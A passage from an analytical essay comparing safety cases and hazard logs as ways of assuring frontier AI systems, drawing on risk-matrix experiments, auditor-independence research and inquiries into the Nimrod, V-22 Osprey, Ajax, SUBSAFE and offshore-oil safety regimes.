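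Colour may distort decisions too. Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet, from the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, reports that people tended to favour changes that moved a risk from one colour of cell to another. Highly numerate people, who are the most likely to use matrices, showed this bias most. Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman published the full study in 2023. In two randomised experiments, they asked people to choose between ways of reducing a risk or to say how much they would pay for a reduction. Their conclusion, reproduced in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, is more cautious than the leaflet's. They call the evidence preliminary, and they did not find the effect consistently across risks with different levels of impact. They tentatively recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

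Under MIL-STD-882E, people also have a practical reason to move a risk across a boundary, since a lower rating can let a less senior official accept it. An experiment on members of the public with nothing at stake can't measure that incentive. But if colour alone influences people, an AI company's analyst would have two reasons to choose a safeguard that improves a rating while barely reducing the risk.

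### Fallacies in real safety cases

The evidence on written arguments is thinner. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in real safety cases. The study was a document review with no control group. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that readers without specialist knowledge could follow. These covered reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing air traffic across all of Europe's airspace. Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

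| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(The reviewers later decided that one of A's three objections to the waste case was mistaken.)

Of the 29 mistakes, 15 are repetitions of the same faulty inference, so there are fewer different mistakes than the total suggests. Reviewer A stopped marking this inference after the first few times. Another recurring problem was evidence that did not support the claim above it. For example, one claim is that there is sufficient evidence that the design of flight crew training is valid, but only one of the four supporting statements is about validity. The other three are that various parts of the training have a specification, which does not show whether the training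 is any good.

The whole-airspace case included an argument that the airspace was safe because each geographic area was safe. The argument omitted the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring areas. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it tested its model and its classifier separately and assumed the two would be safe together.

The reviewers' disagreement may matter more for AI than the number of fallacies. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer A found four of the eight problems that B found. If the ten problems A found were also half of the total, there were about 20, and both reviewers missed about six. Greenwell and colleagues did not make this calculation, and the numbers are very small, but it suggests that a regulator with a single reviewer would miss many problems.

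The reviewers did not assess whether the three systems were safe, so the review does not show that they were unsafe. Two of the cases were preliminary, and the reviewers expected to find fallacies when they started. They also did not examine hazard logs for the same systems, so the counts can't show that safety cases contain more mistakes than logs. The mistake about flight crew training could easily go unnoticed in a log. If engineers had entered "training specified" as a completed mitigation, a reader would have had no faulty inference to object to.

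Greenwell and colleagues combined their findings with five general lists of fallacies to produce a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look out for. They assumed that safety cases contain no wilful deception, and they left out wishful thinking because it is very unlikely to appear explicitly in an argument. That is a fair description of the documents, but a reader of the finished document cannot see which tests the writers chose not to run. Wishful thinking by a developer that wants to release its model is close to what worries Greenblatt, and Leveson has a similar worry about confirmation bias.

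They also planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would review a set of arguments and mark the fallacious ones, to see whether the list made them more accurate. Experimenters in such a trial know where the errors are, so they can count the ones that every reviewer misses, which isn't possible in a review of real documents.

### Language models on the review panel

Researchers have long hoped to automate some of the work of reviewing safety arguments. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, noted that people still reviewed these arguments by hand and that this required costly expertise. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, have since classified real defeaters, which gives human or machine reviewers a list of objections to try.

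Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used language models to estimate how likely the claims in a safety case are to be true, working with the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Barrett and colleagues adapted this method by replacing all the experts with language models. They argue that other people can reproduce the models' estimates and that the models' reasoning could be more transparent than that of human experts.

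A reproducible estimate can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues explain confidence with the example of a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine are wrong one time in 20, which gives listeners grounds for 95% confidence in the next one. A panel of language models could build a similar record on questions with known answers. That record would be weak evidence of whether a frontier AI safety case is right about a catastrophe, because there is no long series of such cases with known outcomes. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so models that agree may share a mistake. And a developer that put its own model on the panel would be relying partly on its own product to judge its safety case.

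Small doubts add up quickly in the cyber template too. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a seven-component fragment of it requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. They expect developers to find this very hard to achieve, though a case with several separate arguments for the same claim might reach higher confidence.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that quantifying confidence is difficult but that trying can improve a safety case. They also recommend presenting confidence to executives visually rather than in text. In the flood experiments, the standard matrix did little or no better than a paragraph of text, which is a reason to test such visuals first. A diagram of an argument might still work better than a matrix.

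They want people outside the developer to search for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. This is sensible, but their study does not test whether outsiders would report what they found.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on that question comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. For many of them, this means hiring a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet they often charged less for an audit than the measurements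 would have cost, so they were presumably making up some of the readings.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment, run with the regulator, on all 473 plants that had to hire third-party auditors in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of the plants in each region, the researchers changed the system in four ways. Each plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, with a 20% chance of a check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

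Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just within it. The changes made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported higher pollution readings at the plants under the new rules. Those plants then polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones made the largest reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute the reductions to plant operators understanding that the regulator would now get reliable reports. The regulator already reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

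These results matter for both traditions, because a developer could hire a compliant auditor to approve a hazard log as easily as a safety case. The readings just inside the legal limit are a particular warning for AI companies that rely on capability thresholds. If a company's small model scored 9 against a threshold of 12, an auditor whom the company chose and paid might be slow to ask why, or whether better prompting would have produced a 13.

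The experiment introduced all four changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. A government that copied only the random assignment or only the central fund might see a much smaller effect.

Pollution is also much easier to check than the safety of an AI model. The independent agency could measure the same pollutant in the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. An AI regulator could rerun a random fifth of a developer's capability tests, or check that the tasks in a hazard log took place. But it could not check a judgement that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a million in the same way. It also could not pay auditors for making that judgement accurately, because it would probably never learn the right answer.

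The market for AI audits would also differ from Gujarat's because there are few frontier developers, and an auditor who hopes to work for one may be lenient even if a central fund pays for the audit. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, which gave plants a reason to care about what the auditors wrote. A law that required AI audits but let developers choose and pay the auditors would resemble the system Gujarat had before the experiment.

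### A trial of both methods

None of these studies applied both methods to the same system and compared the decisions that followed. Experimenters could do this with AI agents that run a simulated hospital network, where a mistake would hurt nobody. They might build 40 versions of an agent and plant a serious flaw in 20 of them, such as a classifier that misses attacks in one language. The other 20 would have no known flaw, so that a method that led reviewers to reject every version would not get a perfect score.

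Each team of engineers would get the same number of hours with an agent and be randomly assigned to write either a log in the style of MIL-STD-882E or a safety case. Some of the teams with logs could mark a range of severity and probability instead of a single cell, as healthcare professionals did in a survey by Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (*Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*). Every team would receive a bonus if its agent was approved, to imitate a company that wants to release its product. The engineers would also estimate the chance that their agent was dangerous, before and after writing the document. If the teams with safety cases gained more confidence in flawed agents than the teams with logs did, that would be direct evidence for Greenblatt's worry.

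Reviewers would then approve or reject each agent and list the flaws they found. The teams would choose and pay half of the reviewers, and a central fund would assign and pay the others. The main result would be the percentage of flawed agents that reviewers approved under each method. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 40% and 20%, the experimenters would need about 80 reviews of flawed agents for each method, and more if each reviewer judged several agents.

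Such a trial could include only flaws that the experimenters had thought of. They could partly avoid this limit by using older models in which people discovered serious problems after release, and giving the teams only what the developer knew at the time. Participants might remember the famous problems, so the experimenters would have to pick obscure ones. Even then, they could not measure how well either method handles a hazard that nobody has found yet.

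## What accident inquiries found when the paperwork was complete

Accidents test safety methods less precisely than controlled trials do, but they expose real flaws. After an accident, investigators can compare the safety documents with the machine and with the hazard that caused it. The British Nimrod aircraft had a completed safety case when it caught fire in 2006. The American V-22 Osprey had a database of rated risks when two of its known hazards killed 13 people in 2022 and 2023. The British Army's Ajax armoured vehicle is harder to classify, because investigators have not found a single cause and the Ministry of Defence regards the vehicle as safe in the right conditions.

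### The Nimrod safety case

Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, including old ones such as the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft in service since 1969. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

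The safety case covered the hazard that later destroyed an aircraft. The cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying very hot air, ran through a compartment low in the fuselage, where leaking fuel could reach it. The safety case listed a fire there as hazard H73, but included several reassuring claims about it that were false. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which Britain's regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, now gives to people who write safety cases, compares those claims with the real aircraft.

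| Claim in the safety case | The real aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
| Crews used the duct only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some ducting had none |
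| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was a leak every fortnight on operational aircraft |

If the last claim was a rate per aircraft, 26 leaks a year would fit it only if about 3,000 Nimrods had been in the air day and night. (The writers may have meant a rate for each coupling, which would narrow the gap. The choice of unit matters here as much as it does in a risk matrix.)

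Checking the first three claims needed no advanced engineering. A mechanic could have checked the compartment for a fire suppression system, and any crew could have said when they used the duct. But nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, helped prepare the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was available only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

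On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the burning compartment, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to review the causes, and he reported in October 2009. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. It would have left through a valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage and leaked back in near the duct. People who worked on the fleet had already seen fuel do this.

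The Military Aviation Authority points out that on this account both the valve and the duct worked as their designers intended. The crew flew the aircraft correctly, and the mechanics had maintained it properly. An analyst who looked only for parts that might break would not have foreseen the accident, because it came from two working parts placed too close together. AI agents could fail in the same way, for example if a model that follows instructions well reads a web page containing harmful ones.

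### Who failed, and why they thought the aircraft was safe

Haddon-Cave wrote in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73 was in both groups. He found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state, and gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete. The ministry's project team had given the task to a fairly junior person and did not read the company's reports carefully. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong.

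QinetiQ should have guarded against both of these failures. Its staff signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports, and the person it sent to the critical handover meeting was poorly briefed. QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and the project team had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, so nobody reviewing the case understood that their job was to look for mistakes.

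BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly true. Enemy presence cut short the investigators' work at the crash scene and most of the wreckage later disappeared, though they had photographs of the scene and some recovered recording equipment. The military board that first investigated thought a leaking coupling was as likely a cause as an overflow. But the compartment had no fire suppression system, so the safety case was inadequate whichever way the fuel got in.

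Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as documentation of something they already knew. Littlewood and Strigini's work shows why a good record supports only modest claims about the future, even if nothing changes. But engineers had added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment to the Nimrod in about 1989, the aircraft flew more often from the late 1990s, and the ministry kept postponing its retirement. The record wasn't clean either, since the fleet had already lost at least three aircraft, including one that its crew ditched with a fire on board that they could not put out.

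An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about a new model because its last three models caused no disaster. The assumption would be less justified than the RAF's, since each new model differs from its predecessors more than an old Nimrod differs from a new one.

Some of the causes had little to do with safety cases. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod review, describes a ministry that was reorganising itself almost continuously while its logistics branch tried to cut costs by 20%. The ministry abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF, ended full airworthiness audits and removed a senior tier of officers from the chain of responsibility. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people, but officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A former senior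 officer recalled that by 2004 the way to get ahead was to stay on top of your budget. The team was overstretched, and would presumably have filled in an American hazard log just as badly.

### Shorter and more sceptical cases

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) still called safety cases "invaluable", although he thought they had become part of the problem in some fields. He had listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. For example, the documents were too long and hard to read, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process but not whether the argument was right. Worst of all, the writers set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

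Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases in the early 2000s. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the method but renaming it "Risk Case", to remind everybody that the job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. Clymer and colleagues use "risk case" differently for AI, to mean an argument that a system is dangerous. Haddon-Cave said a Risk Case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents, and that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft should have a major role in writing it. He also wanted a simpler definition, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". The ministry's current standard adopts neither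 the name nor the definition, and still calls for a structured argument that the system is safe.

Writers can follow his preference for short documents and still heed the warning that a short safety case can pack ten doubtful claims into one sentence, if they save space by leaving out minor hazards and repetition. A reviewer of an AI model needs every step of the argument about mass-casualty weapons but could do without a long section on the model's spelling mistakes.

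"Home-grown" is harder to apply to AI. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator and the armed services to do the work instead of the manufacturer, so AI developers don't comply by writing their own documents. For a model that a hospital uses to manage its network, a regulator and the hospital would have to write the case, although they know far less than the developer about how the model came to behave as it does. The hospital's staff would still know things the developer doesn't, such as whether anyone reads the commands before approving them. The claim that crews used the Nimrod's duct only at engine start was the kind of error that users could catch. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to write the argument and for users to check every claim about use.

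He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe, and should identify where more work is needed. A BAE Systems engineer with a 40% backlog could have honestly written such a safety case. Under the usual wording, the engineer would have had to write that the case had failed, which is allowed but takes more courage.

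### The V-22 Osprey's risk records

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The US Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy use it, and a joint program office manages all three versions. The office keeps a database of risk assessments, each rated for severity and probability in the style of MIL-STD-882E.

Two entries were especially important. One covered "hard clutch engagement", in which a slipping clutch suddenly grips again and sends a surge of power through the aircraft. Engineers first saw this in 2010. They rated it 1D (Catastrophic and Remote), a Serious risk. The other entry covered inclusions, impurities in the gear steel that can start a crack. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet that has read some of the unpublished assessments, reports that the Navy had known about this risk for more than a decade.

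In June 2022 a hard clutch engagement brought down an Osprey in California and killed five Marines. In November 2023 a gearbox failed on an Air Force Osprey off Japan, and all eight people on board died. Engineering reports suggested that an inclusion, an impurity in the metal, had probably cracked a gear. Two other fatal crashes brought the total since 2022 to 20 deaths. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), the Marine Corps and the Air Force both had higher rates of serious accidents in 2023 and 2024 than their averages for the previous eight years. The Marine Corps rate rose from about 8.6 to 13.9 per 100,000 flight hours.

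GAO and the Navy each published a review of V-22 Osprey safety on 12 December 2025. The Navy's reviewers counted 12 mishaps in the most serious class over four years. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* reports that seven of them involved failed parts and the program office already had those risks in its database. Such risks led to catastrophic outcomes in five of the 12.

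The two reviews give counts of unresolved risks that are easy to confuse.

| | GAO | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| What it counted | All risk assessments since 2010 | Unresolved risks of Catastrophic severity |
| Unresolved | 34 of 79 (19 open, 15 monitored) | 28 (12 rated 1D, 16 rated 1E) |
| After removing six general aviation risks | 28 | No such step reported |
| Age of the 28 | Median of about 9 years | Average of more than 10 years |

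GAO reached its count of 28 by removing six risks from its list of 34. Those six, such as bird strikes, affect any military aircraft, and officials had accepted them for the life of the programme. The Navy's 28 comes from a separate count. The two lists probably overlap heavily but are unlikely to be identical, because the Navy's reviewers also listed an unresolved Serious risk of lower severity outside their 28. GAO's count should include that risk, since it covers both Serious and Medium risks. On either count, the program office had about thirty unresolved risks, many of them identified before the people flying the aircraft began their careers.

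People had already worked on some of the "unresolved" risks. Moldafsky (2026) explains in *Osprey Aircraft*, her testimony to Congress on GAO's findings, that the office has identified an "open" risk but not yet analysed or mitigated it, and is still studying trends in a "monitored" one. The Navy's list also includes risks that the office had already reduced and then accepted. For the clutch, engineers had tried a redesign, run tests and updated the pilots' simulators. But they did not fully understand how the part failed, and the events continued until 2023, when the programme limited how long the part could stay in service.

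### Why the known risks stayed

The Navy's reviewers wrote that the office had found the risks but did not fix them promptly because engineering solutions, funding and urgency were limited. They also found that the Navy did not regularly add up the risks an aircraft had accumulated since its original certification. The matrix makes this accumulation easy to overlook. Each of the 12 risks rated 1D has at least a one-in-a-million chance per flight hour of causing a catastrophe. Together they come to at least 12 in a million, or one catastrophe every 83,000 hours, but that total is still within the Remote level, so combining all 12 into one entry would give the same 1D rating as any one of them.

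The gears show the same weakness. A 2024 assessment estimated that a purer steel would lower the risk of failures from inclusions by 85%, but that the risk would still be rated 1D "for the foreseeable future". The reduced rate would still be above one in a million flight hours, so the original rate must have been at least 6.7 in a million. A manager who wanted a better rating had no reason to buy the new gears. The Navy chose them anyway, so people do not always follow the ratings. Defense One reports that the full repair will take until 2034.

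GAO's complaints were about people and organisation. Nobody had clear responsibility for making sure known risks were resolved. The investigation of the 2023 crash found that the program office had not shared the findings of its earlier gearbox assessments, so the services could not adapt their training and guidance. Moldafsky also testified that squadrons had named tired maintenance crews and inexperienced aircrew among their top safety problems. The program office had ruled these out of scope because each service manages its own personnel. Yet human error during operations accounted for 138 of the 242 causes reported for serious accidents, against 73 for failed parts, so even a complete record of mechanical hazards would have left out many of the causes.

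SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025), a commentary on a defence website, disputes this reading. It argues that GAO attributed very different accidents to the aircraft itself, and separated mechanical risks too sharply from problems with maintenance or experience. The first objection is fair for the raw accident rates, which don't distinguish mechanical faults from maintenance errors. The second seems misdirected, because according to GAO the program office had made that separation, and GAO's first recommendation was to consider both kinds of risk together.

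The Navy also drew a more favourable conclusion than its own figures might suggest. When it announced the review, NAVAIR (2025), the command responsible for Navy aircraft, reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy under existing controls and said it was acting on 32 recommendations. Earlier reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had led to little action, partly because nobody tracked their recommendations. As of July 2026, GAO still listed all five of its own recommendations as open.

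### Ajax and the meaning of "safe"

Ajax is a family of armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. The Ministry of Defence had declared it ready for initial operations, but began several investigations after problems on Exercise Titan Storm in November 2025. The minister responsible reported the results to Parliament in July 2026, in the ministry's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026). The army's safety investigators had found "no single causal mechanism" but a combination of factors. A panel of 51 independent experts agreed with them that the vehicle was safe if crews operated and maintained it within the correct parameters. The panel still made 41 recommendations, on subjects including vibration, noise, motion sickness, maintenance and training.

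It is too early to call this a second Nimrod, because the minister did not mention the vehicle's safety case and neither of the findings he reported identifies a false claim in it. If crews could reasonably have been expected to stay within the parameters, the safety argument may have been sound and the fault lies in how the army used or maintained the vehicle. If ordinary soldiers on an ordinary exercise could not stay within them, any argument that depended on those parameters did not describe the vehicle as soldiers would actually use it. A further review, due in autumn 2026, is examining the events that led the ministry to declare the vehicle ready, including the quality of advice to ministers. By July the army had restarted trials and accepted 16 vehicles.

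The dispute matters for AI because a developer can always make its safety claim easier to defend by narrowing the conditions. "The model is safe when users follow our terms" may be true, but a regulator would learn nothing from it about users who break them. A safety case should have to show that people will keep to the conditions it assumes. The British definition refers to a stated use in a stated environment, which lets reviewers demand this evidence but does not require them to.

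### Which failures belong to which method

The Osprey's clutch was a known hazard that stayed dangerous. One would expect this failure from a hazard log, because an entry can be accurate and correctly rated while the aircraft flies for 12 years before a fatal crash. The Nimrod had the same problem, since hazard H73 was an open entry for part of the time. The ALARP principle is stricter on paper than the American rule, but it did not help because the project team rated the hazard "tolerable" without the analysis to support that rating. The difference between the two methods is fairly small here, since neither can get a hazard fixed when an organisation has no money or no urgency.

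The logs did make the neglect measurable. GAO could calculate a median age, and the Navy's reviewers could compare the Osprey with every other aircraft in the fleet, only because the program office had recorded each risk with a date and a rating. A regulator could make these checks every year, rather than after 20 deaths. It would have to stop AI developers from starting a new log for each model. If users could talk each of the last four models out of refusing, the hazard dates from the first of them, but a new log would record it as new.

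Wrongly arguing a hazard away is a bigger danger in a safety case than in task-based system safety, because the writer of a safety case needs reasons to call the system safe. The Nimrod safety case cited a fire suppression system that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority notes that such a false claim could also discourage others from thinking hard about the hazard. Anyone who read the Osprey's entry for the clutch would at least have learned that it could kill people.

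A log can also contain false reassurance. An engineer could have entered the same nonexistent suppression system in one as a mitigation. MIL-STD-882E requires somebody to verify each mitigation, and an inspection would have exposed this one, but British contractors also need evidence for their claims, and nobody asked for it in the Nimrod's case. The Osprey's engineers believed for years that their changes to the clutch were helping more than they were. That was an honest mistake about a poorly understood part, and failures of AI safeguards will probably resemble it more than they resemble the Nimrod's errors.

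Kelly has described a trap in combining the two methods. A writer claims in a tidy diagram that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, and cites the hazard log as evidence. The reader assumes that the log proves the claim, while whoever keeps the log assumes that the argument does. With 40% of the hazards still open, a reviewer who had checked the log and counted the open entries would have rejected the claim in an afternoon.

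A reviewer who fails to challenge the work is a problem for both methods, but does more damage to a safety case, because someone needs to counter the writer's bias towards concluding that the system is safe. QinetiQ's failure also complicates the lesson from the Gujarat experiment, where auditors became more honest once the plants no longer chose and paid them. QinetiQ was advising the ministry's project team, not BAE Systems, so it had no obvious financial reason to go easy on the manufacturer, yet its staff did not read the reports. An AI regulator would therefore have to do more than control who pays the reviewers. It could ask them to list the claims they had tested and the mistakes they had found, which is hard to do convincingly without reading the documents.

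Reviewers challenged the Osprey programme three times between 2001 and 2017, and little happened. If nobody has to answer criticism, an AI developer could publish its safety documents, receive excellent objections from outside experts and still release the model on schedule.

In both accidents, the people at risk also lacked information that others had. The Kinloss crews didn't know about their safety case, and Osprey crews didn't know what the office had learned about the gearbox. If they had known, they could have corrected errors and changed how they flew. With a frontier model, the people at risk may be members of the public who have never used it, so telling users is not enough. Some details would help attackers, but a developer could tell hospitals what kind of attack to expect without publishing the method.

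### What inquiries cannot see

Investigators study systems that failed, so it is hard to judge either method from their reports. Suppose nine in ten military aircraft had a poor safety case. About nine in ten crashes would then involve a poor safety case even if the documents had no effect on safety. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, so poor ones were apparently common, and most of the aircraft they covered did not explode. His judgement that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230 is convincing because the warnings were specific. They included a burst duct on another Nimrod in 2004, which he called a potential "wake up call". But he was judging one aircraft, and he already knew where the fire had started.

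Successes in safety work are mostly invisible because no inquiry opens when an accident is prevented. The Osprey's program office closed 45 of its 79 risk assessments, and some of that work may have prevented crashes. In Britain, an engineer has probably noticed a dangerous pipe while trying to write down why it was safe.

The Navy's comparison across its fleet partly corrects this, because it includes aircraft without a string of fatal crashes. The Osprey had more unresolved 1D risks than any other Navy aircraft, as one would expect if neglected entries lead to accidents. The F-35 fighter had more unresolved catastrophic risks in total, but only two were 1D. However, the Osprey was also the first aircraft of its kind to enter service, and a difficult new design could produce both a long list of risks and a high accident rate, even in a well-run programme.

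Near misses would be better evidence than crashes, because there are more of them and they show how an organisation responds to a warning while there is still time. In November 2024 another Osprey gear failed because of an inclusion, and the aircraft landed safely. The military grounded part of the fleet, added new controls and placed extra restrictions on aircraft with fairly new gears, which had proved the most likely to fail. It imposed those restrictions only after a gear broke, although the entry had been in the database for years.

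## What the safety records of whole industries show

Accident inquiries examine only systems that failed, but accident counts for a whole industry also cover those that worked, so in principle they could show which method prevents more accidents. Critics of safety cases usually cite American submarines and airliners, which must meet detailed requirements, while supporters cite British offshore oil.

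### Submarines before and after 1963

In April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank with 129 people on board. The US Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme of requirements for the parts that keep the sea out of a submarine or help it surface after flooding. Shipyards must use "objective quality evidence" to show that they met the requirements, such as a recorded X-ray of a weld rather than a foreman's opinion that the weld looked sound. According to Thresher Base, a submarine veterans' group, certification covers design, materials, fabrication and testing, and the Navy must keep the records, including the original composition of the metal, for the submarine's whole life. Auditors check the evidence for each submarine before the Navy certifies the vessel, and they periodically audit the shipyards and contractors.

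The Navy told Congress in 2003 that it had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since, according to testimony reproduced by SpaceRef. The 16 accidents killed 454 people, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The later loss was USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and did not have a SUBSAFE certificate. NAVSEA, the command responsible for Navy ships, says the cause is unknown.

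The Navy usually describes the earlier losses as an average of one every three years. That average hides a large improvement before SUBSAFE existed:

| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 to 1944 | 13 | One every 2.3 years |
| 1945 to April 1963 | 3 | One every 6 years |
| April 1963 to 2003 | 1 | One in 40 years |

If the loss rate had not changed between 1945 and 2003, there would be about a 9% chance that at least three of the four losses came before SUBSAFE. The Navy started the programme because the Thresher sank, so the earlier period was bound to end with a loss. If the Thresher is left out, the chance that at least two of the other three losses came before SUBSAFE rises to about 23%. These calculations ignore changes in the size of the fleet. The programme may well have saved submarines, but the losses since 1945 are too few to prove it.

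Even the number of submarines lost is open to dispute. In *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (2018), Samuel Cox, the director of the Navy's history office (not the Cox who studied risk matrices), points out that some submarines sank before entering service and others returned to service after salvage. He also reminds readers to compare the losses with several thousand safe patrols.

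A clear success for SUBSAFE would still be only indirect evidence for MIL-STD-882E. SUBSAFE sets technical requirements against one well-understood danger, whereas MIL-STD-882E requires the contractor to find the dangers and rate them. The Navy also had time to get its requirements right, changing them 37 times over 11 years before issuing them as a manual in 1974.

### The unwritten argument behind airliner software

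For about two decades, complying with the standard DO-178B was the main way to get software approved for airliners (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate ‘78*). Its successor, DO-178C, came out in December 2011. Both standards set objectives for developing and checking software, but DO-178B gave little or no explanation of why meeting a particular objective would make an aircraft safer.

In September 2012 Holloway, a NASA researcher, began reconstructing the unstated reasoning behind the aircraft software standard DO-178C, in a project sponsored by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. He found that the standard contains an implicit assurance case, which Holloway and Graydon (2018) made explicit in *Explicate ’78*. The case's top claim is roughly that the software performs its intended function with enough confidence in its safety to meet the airworthiness rules. According to Rushby's *New Challenges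 In Certification For Aircraft Software*, such an argument can go unwritten because the people who draft a standard debate what evidence would show that a whole class of systems is safe, but publish only the list of evidence.

A good task list can therefore be the result of a safety argument that others have already worked out. Reusing it saves much work when the next system resembles the earlier ones. If it doesn't, engineers who follow the list may not notice that one of its assumptions no longer holds. DO-178C, for instance, assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do in enough detail to check the code against it, which nobody can do for everything a language model might be asked.

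Airliners' safety record depends more on the quality of the engineering than on testing. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that engineers begin the final tests already confident that the software has few or no critical faults. If they are justifiably 95% confident that it has none, the chance that it will ever fail critically is at most 5%, and successful tests can lower that further. The developer of a frontier model can't start with that confidence, because it knows that the model still has faults.

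Aviation's low accident rate also depends on pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and accident investigators. The rate is good evidence that the whole system works, but it shows little about how much the software standard contributes.

### British offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, argues that one of the old rules, on water sprays for fighting fires, had made things worse. He thinks concentrating the available water where it mattered would have been much more effective.

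Zotov also claims that major accidents, which used to recur in the North Sea, have ceased since safety cases came in. Official statistics can't show whether safety cases were the reason. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts hydrocarbon releases, which are leaks of oil or gas that could catch fire. But the series listed in HSE's *Offshore statistics* starts in 1992, about when the safety case regime began, so it gives no earlier rate for comparison. HSE's *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2026) also describes its recent quarterly data as unofficial and not validated.

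Deaths are easier to count than leaks, but a single disaster dominates the total. If disasters like Piper Alpha happened once every 25 years on average under the old rules, and safety cases had no effect, there would still have been about a one in three chance of none in the 28 years between 1993 and Zotov's article. HSE also has a separate series for helicopter accidents, so the death toll depends on whether it includes people who died travelling to or from a platform.

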